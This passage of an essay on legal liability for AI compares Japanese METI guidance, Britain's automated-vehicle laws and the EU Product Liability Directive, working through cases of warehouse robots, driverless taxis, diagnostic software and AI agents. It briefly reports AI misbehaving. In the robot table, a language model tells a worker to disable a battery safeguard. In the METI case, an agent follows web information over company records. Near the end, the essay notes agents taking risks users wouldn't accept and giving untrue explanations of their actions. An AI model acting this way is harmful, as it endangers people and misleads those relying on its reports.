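In both classes, developers and providers have a duty to design the AI safely and explain it properly. METI expects more of them when the AI is substitutive, because nobody will correct a bad output before it does harm. They have to make the AI as accurate as is reasonably feasible, plan for the errors that remain, and tell users where people should stay involved.

METI's fifth case resembles ChestLink. An AI checks X-ray images of newly made bags for foreign objects and passes uncertain images to human inspectors, which roughly halves inspection time. METI takes its standard from a 2014 Tokyo ruling, under which an inspection firm had to find most of the objects that a person of average attentiveness would find. A hospital would presumably have to meet a higher standard, since courts expect more care when a mistake can kill.

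### A robot in a warehouse

The sixth case involves a cart-like robot that weighs 300 kilograms and carries loads of up to 500 kilograms at walking pace. METI treats its driving as substitutive and works through several accidents:

| What went wrong | Who is probably liable | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| A software bug made the robot brake too late and hit a worker | Manufacturer | A basic safety function failed, and the warehouse couldn't have guarded against it |
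| The warehouse neglected to clean the sensors, and the robot hit a worker | Warehouse | The manufacturer had explained the risk and the maintenance |
| The AI didn't recognise a worker carrying a stepladder sideways, who then stepped in front of the robot | Possibly the warehouse | The emergency stop worked, and the warehouse could have paused the robot during unusual work |
| The robot's built-in language model told a worker to disable a battery safeguard, which led to a fire | Manufacturer, perhaps for a reduced sum | A worker shouldn't have been able to disable the safeguard |

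Under Japanese law, a robot's manufacturer is subject to product liability because the robot is a physical object. Software alone isn't a "product", so someone harmed by a program that isn't part of a device has to prove negligence.

It is hard to say when a robot that chooses its own movements is defective. One method is to compare its overall accident rate with that of human workers. Another is to consider whether a human forklift driver would have avoided the particular accident. These methods can give different answers, because a robot with a dangerous bug may still have fewer accidents than forklifts. METI counts a good overall record in the manufacturer's favour but would probably still find such a robot defective, since it could have been built without the bug. That seems right, for the same reason that Waymo's low crash rate in cities didn't excuse its driving in closed freeway lanes.

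METI's experts disagreed about bugs introduced by an update after the sale. Liability under Japanese law depends on the product's condition at delivery, so some would count a new bug as a defect only if the robot already needed an update when the customer received it. Others would treat each update as a new delivery. The disagreement matters for driverless cars because a faulty update made Waymo's taxis pass stopped school buses.

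### Britain assigns the driver's duties by law

Under Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the government will authorise vehicles that can drive themselves "safely and legally". A vehicle qualifies only if nobody has to monitor it or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention". The authorisation specifies where and in what conditions the vehicle can drive itself, much like an operational design domain.

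Each vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", which is likely to be its manufacturer or software developer and is responsible for ensuring that the vehicle continues to meet the legal test. If the vehicle travels with no user in charge, as a driverless taxi does, a licensed operator must also oversee the journey and has general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems. Running such a vehicle will be a crime unless it has both an authorised system and a licensed operator.

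Other vehicles will have a "user-in-charge", a person who sits at the controls but isn't driving. The user will be immune from prosecution for the way the car drives itself, for example if it runs a red light. The immunity ends if the car signals the user to take over and the user doesn't do so in the time allowed. The car must still deal safely with a user who fails to respond. Users must also pay tolls, be fit to drive and not leave the car somewhere illegal.

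The act takes a similar approach to holding companies to account when there is no driver. A vehicle "commits a traffic infraction" if it does something that would be an offence with a person in control. Regulators don't have to prove anything about that hypothetical person's state of mind. The government can suspend the vehicle's authorisation after a single infraction. Companies will also commit a crime if they give false safety information or withhold safety information, which would cover conduct like Cruise's.

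The government must aim for vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation that opened in June, explains that this is a higher standard than the average driver meets. The department proposes to assess the vehicles' behaviour, such as anticipating hazards and obeying traffic rules, instead of setting a maximum crash rate.

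This avoids the problem that nobody knows how often careful drivers crash. But it depends on the department's assumption that cars which behave carefully in tests will have fewer crashes. Some respondents to an earlier consultation wanted a stricter standard. The department replied that nobody has defined one that can be measured, and that trying to do so would delay cars that could make the roads safer. It also considers zero collisions unrealistic, so cars that meet the standard will still hurt some people.

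An older law, the *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018*, covers compensation. Its first part, *Automated vehicles*, makes the insurer liable if an insured vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, and the victim doesn't have to prove that anyone was at fault. The insurer can limit its liability only in a few situations, such as when the owner has failed to install a safety-critical update.

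The insurer can then reclaim the money from anyone liable under ordinary negligence or product liability law, according to HSF Kramer's *Green light for new Automated and Electric Vehicles Act* (2018). The victim has therefore already been paid when the insurer and the manufacturer, who can both afford experts, argue about whether the software was defective.

Much of this isn't yet in force. As of June 2026, the government had no power to authorise a self-driving vehicle, so the immunity didn't protect anyone. But since 15 May it has been able to issue permits for automated taxi and bus services. Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime* (2026) counts these permits among the first significant parts of the 2024 act to take effect. CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026) gives the second half of 2027 as the expected date for the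 rest. The insurance rule came into force in 2021, but it covers only vehicles on a government list until the new authorisations replace that list.

### The EU's Product Liability Directive

EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put the revised Product Liability Directive into national law. It applies to products that go on sale after that date. Unlike the 1985 version, it explicitly counts software as a product, including AI that runs on a company's server.

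Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how the manufacturer presented the product, how people could be expected to use it, and whether it can keep learning after the sale. A manufacturer can usually avoid liability for a defect that arose later, but not if the defect came from an update under the manufacturer's control or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety. This settles the question that divided METI's experts.

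The claimant still has to prove the defect, the harm and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier in two ways. Once a claimant has shown that the claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with some protection for trade secrets. Courts must also presume certain facts unless the company disproves them. They presume a defect in any of these situations:

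- The company doesn't disclose the evidence.
- The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm.
- The product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.

If the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely for the court to presume it.

Japanese courts have some similar powers. They have presumed a defect when a product behaved abnormally in ordinary use, but METI points out that abnormal behaviour is hard to define for a machine whose behaviour varies. The courts can also order a company to produce documents, although the company may be able to refuse if they contain trade secrets.

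The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not purely financial loss. It applies only to manufacturers and others who supply the product. A clinic that used a good product carelessly would be liable only under national law.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to help with claims that depend on proving fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's carelessness had led to the AI's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. A patient suing a clinic for carelessness therefore has to rely on national law.

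### A pedestrian hit by an approved car

Suppose a driverless taxi that has passed every approval test turns at a junction on a wet evening and breaks a pedestrian's leg. The software recognised the pedestrian too late because of a large umbrella. This is how the claim would probably go, assuming that Britain's new rules are in force and the EU's directive covers the car:

| Place | Who pays first | What the pedestrian must prove | Who may pay in the end |
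|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | The taxi's insurer | The taxi caused the accident while driving itself | The manufacturer, if the insurer proves a defect or negligence |
| Japan | The taxi company and its insurer | The operation of the taxi caused the injury | The manufacturer, if the taxi company or insurer proves a defect |
| EU | Usually the taxi's owner or insurer, under national traffic law | Depends on the country, but often not fault | The manufacturer, if the pedestrian or insurer proves a defect |

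Japan's result comes from a 1955 law on road accidents, not from METI's guidance. The law makes whoever operates a vehicle for their own benefit liable for injuries. To avoid paying, the taxi company would have to prove that it took proper care, that someone else was at fault and that the taxi had no defect. METI's two classes matter more for machines that no such law covers, such as the warehouse robot.

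In Britain, the taxi's insurer can be liable even if the taxi passed every approval test, because the pedestrian's claim doesn't depend on a defect. The insurer could still argue that the taxi didn't cause the accident, for example if the pedestrian ran out so late that no driver could have stopped. If the pedestrian was partly to blame, the insurer would pay less.

In Japan, approval helps the manufacturer but doesn't rule out liability. METI cites a court that presumed a child seat had no defect in the way it held the child because it met the national standard. But Harada, a member of a government working group, explained in the Digital Agency's *The 5th Meeting of the Sub-Working Group on Social Rules* (2024) that a company can follow every safety regulation and still be liable.

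The position in the EU is similar. A manufacturer can defend itself by showing that the law required the faulty design, but approval tests usually permit a design without requiring it. In most countries, the manufacturer can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time.

Harada also outlined a more radical approach for accidents whose cause is difficult to identify. Users, manufacturers and the state would pay into a fund that compensates victims. Investigators would still study each accident, but their findings would change only the share each group paid the following year. Manufacturers with better safety ratings would pay less. Harada admitted that the scheme would probably be too expensive to be feasible.

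A fund might pay victims faster than a court would, but some victims want more than compensation. At the same meeting, Matsunaga, who lost his wife and daughter in a 2019 crash, spoke for an association of bereaved families. The association supports driverless cars but thinks the public won't trust them if manufacturers can never face criminal punishment for selling cars that break traffic law.

### A missed diagnosis

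Suppose the software in an approved eye test at a family doctor's clinic misses eye disease in a patient with diabetes, who loses some sight before the next test. Britain, Japan and the EU have no equivalent of car insurance that would pay the patient without proof of a defect or negligence, so the patient is in a much weaker position than the pedestrian.

In Japan, the health ministry told doctors in 2018 that they remain responsible for the final decision when they use AI to diagnose. The economy ministry (METI) treats AI as assistive if the law requires a final human judgement. A court would therefore examine the family doctor's decision, even though the doctor couldn't have seen the mistake. If the court found that the doctor had reasonably trusted an approved test, the patient would have to show that the developer had designed or explained the test badly.

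Britain's two vehicle acts don't help the patient either. The patient could try to prove that the clinic or the developer was negligent. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 allows claims for defective products without proof of negligence, but it predates this kind of software, and it is unclear whether a program by itself counts as a product.

The EU's directive gives the patient the best chance of a successful claim, because they can sue the developer without proving carelessness. But a missed case isn't necessarily a defect. If a company discloses that its test misses about 13 in 100 cases, patients may not be entitled to expect better. The claim would be stronger if the software had performed worse than the company stated. The maker of IDx-DR has agreed by contract to cover errors, but that promise is to clinics, and patients elsewhere can't count on a similar one.

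Even if the software was worse than it should have been, the patient has to show that better software would have found the disease. In METI's bag inspection case, the AI detects 70 percent of foreign objects when it should detect 90 percent. At those rates, the eye test software would miss 30 of every 100 patients with the disease, and better software would miss 10. If the better software also found everyone the worse version did, it would have found 20 of the 30 missed patients, so the chance that it would have found a particular missed patient's disease is two in three.

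A two-in-three chance could be enough in an English court, where a claimant only needs to show that something is more likely than not. Japanese courts require "a high degree of probability", so the same patient might lose there. If the software should have detected 80 percent, the chance would fall to one in three. On the statistics alone, none of the 30 patients could then win in England, although better software would have found 10 of them.

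One solution is to pay each patient in proportion to the probability. Some Japanese courts did this for victims of Minamata disease, a form of mercury poisoning, when it was uncertain whether a claimant had the disease. METI thinks the approach has limited use for AI, partly because the probability is hard to estimate. That is a fair concern, but the estimate would often be better for a medical test that has been studied in a large trial than in most other cases.

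### AI agents

METI's seventh case is about an AI agent that answers customers' questions for a company selling online courses. A customer asks whether a public subsidy covers a course. The company's records list the course as ineligible, but the agent finds information online suggesting that the subsidy applies widely. It tells the customer that the course is eligible and recommends buying it.

METI thinks the agent could belong to either class. Customers get answers faster, including at night and on holidays, which could justify leaving the answers to the AI. But the company's process as a whole would have to be as reliable as a competent employee, perhaps with a person handling difficult questions. If the agent isn't accurate enough for that, the company should have staff check its answers and may be negligent if it doesn't. The developer has to make sure the agent handles outside information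 properly. METI doesn't go into much more detail because the methods for controlling agents are still changing quickly.

The customer loses only money, so this agent isn't high-risk, and the EU's directive wouldn't cover the loss. But an agent that managed a hospital's drug orders could make the same kind of mistake by following a website instead of the hospital's dosing rules. That agent would be high-risk, and it would be unsupervised if its orders took effect before anyone checked them.

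Reed and colleagues explain that AI agents are difficult for the law because people are usually responsible for what they control, and an agent's user controls only the goal. They object to solving this by treating agents like employees, because agents are less predictable. An agent may confuse correlation with causation or take risks that its user wouldn't accept, and its explanation of what it did may not be true.

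There is also a legal obstacle to treating AI agents as employees. An employer has to pay for an employee's negligence even if the employer did nothing wrong. But an AI agent isn't a person and can't be negligent in law, so its user can't be made liable in the same way. Lawmakers could change this by making users liable whenever an agent does something that would be negligent if a person did it. Britain's definition of a traffic infraction already uses a similar test.

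Making the user pay for everything could be unfair, though, because the user may know little about the agent's weaknesses. The developer knows more about how the underlying model tends to fail, but not how each customer will use it. Other companies may adapt the model before it reaches the user, and some faults appear only when all the parts work together. Reed and colleagues, who write about regulation rather than compensation, would keep the user primarily responsible, but would also give the other companies responsibility according to what each contributed, knew and could have prevented.

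This is fair to the companies, but it would be hard on an injured person who had to work out each company's share before getting any money. Britain's insurance rule avoids this by having one party pay first and seek contributions from the others later. The rule works for cars because insurance is compulsory and it is usually clear which car was involved. Lawmakers could require similar insurance for agents that do dangerous work, but they would first have to decide who must buy it when one company's agent hands part of a task to another's.
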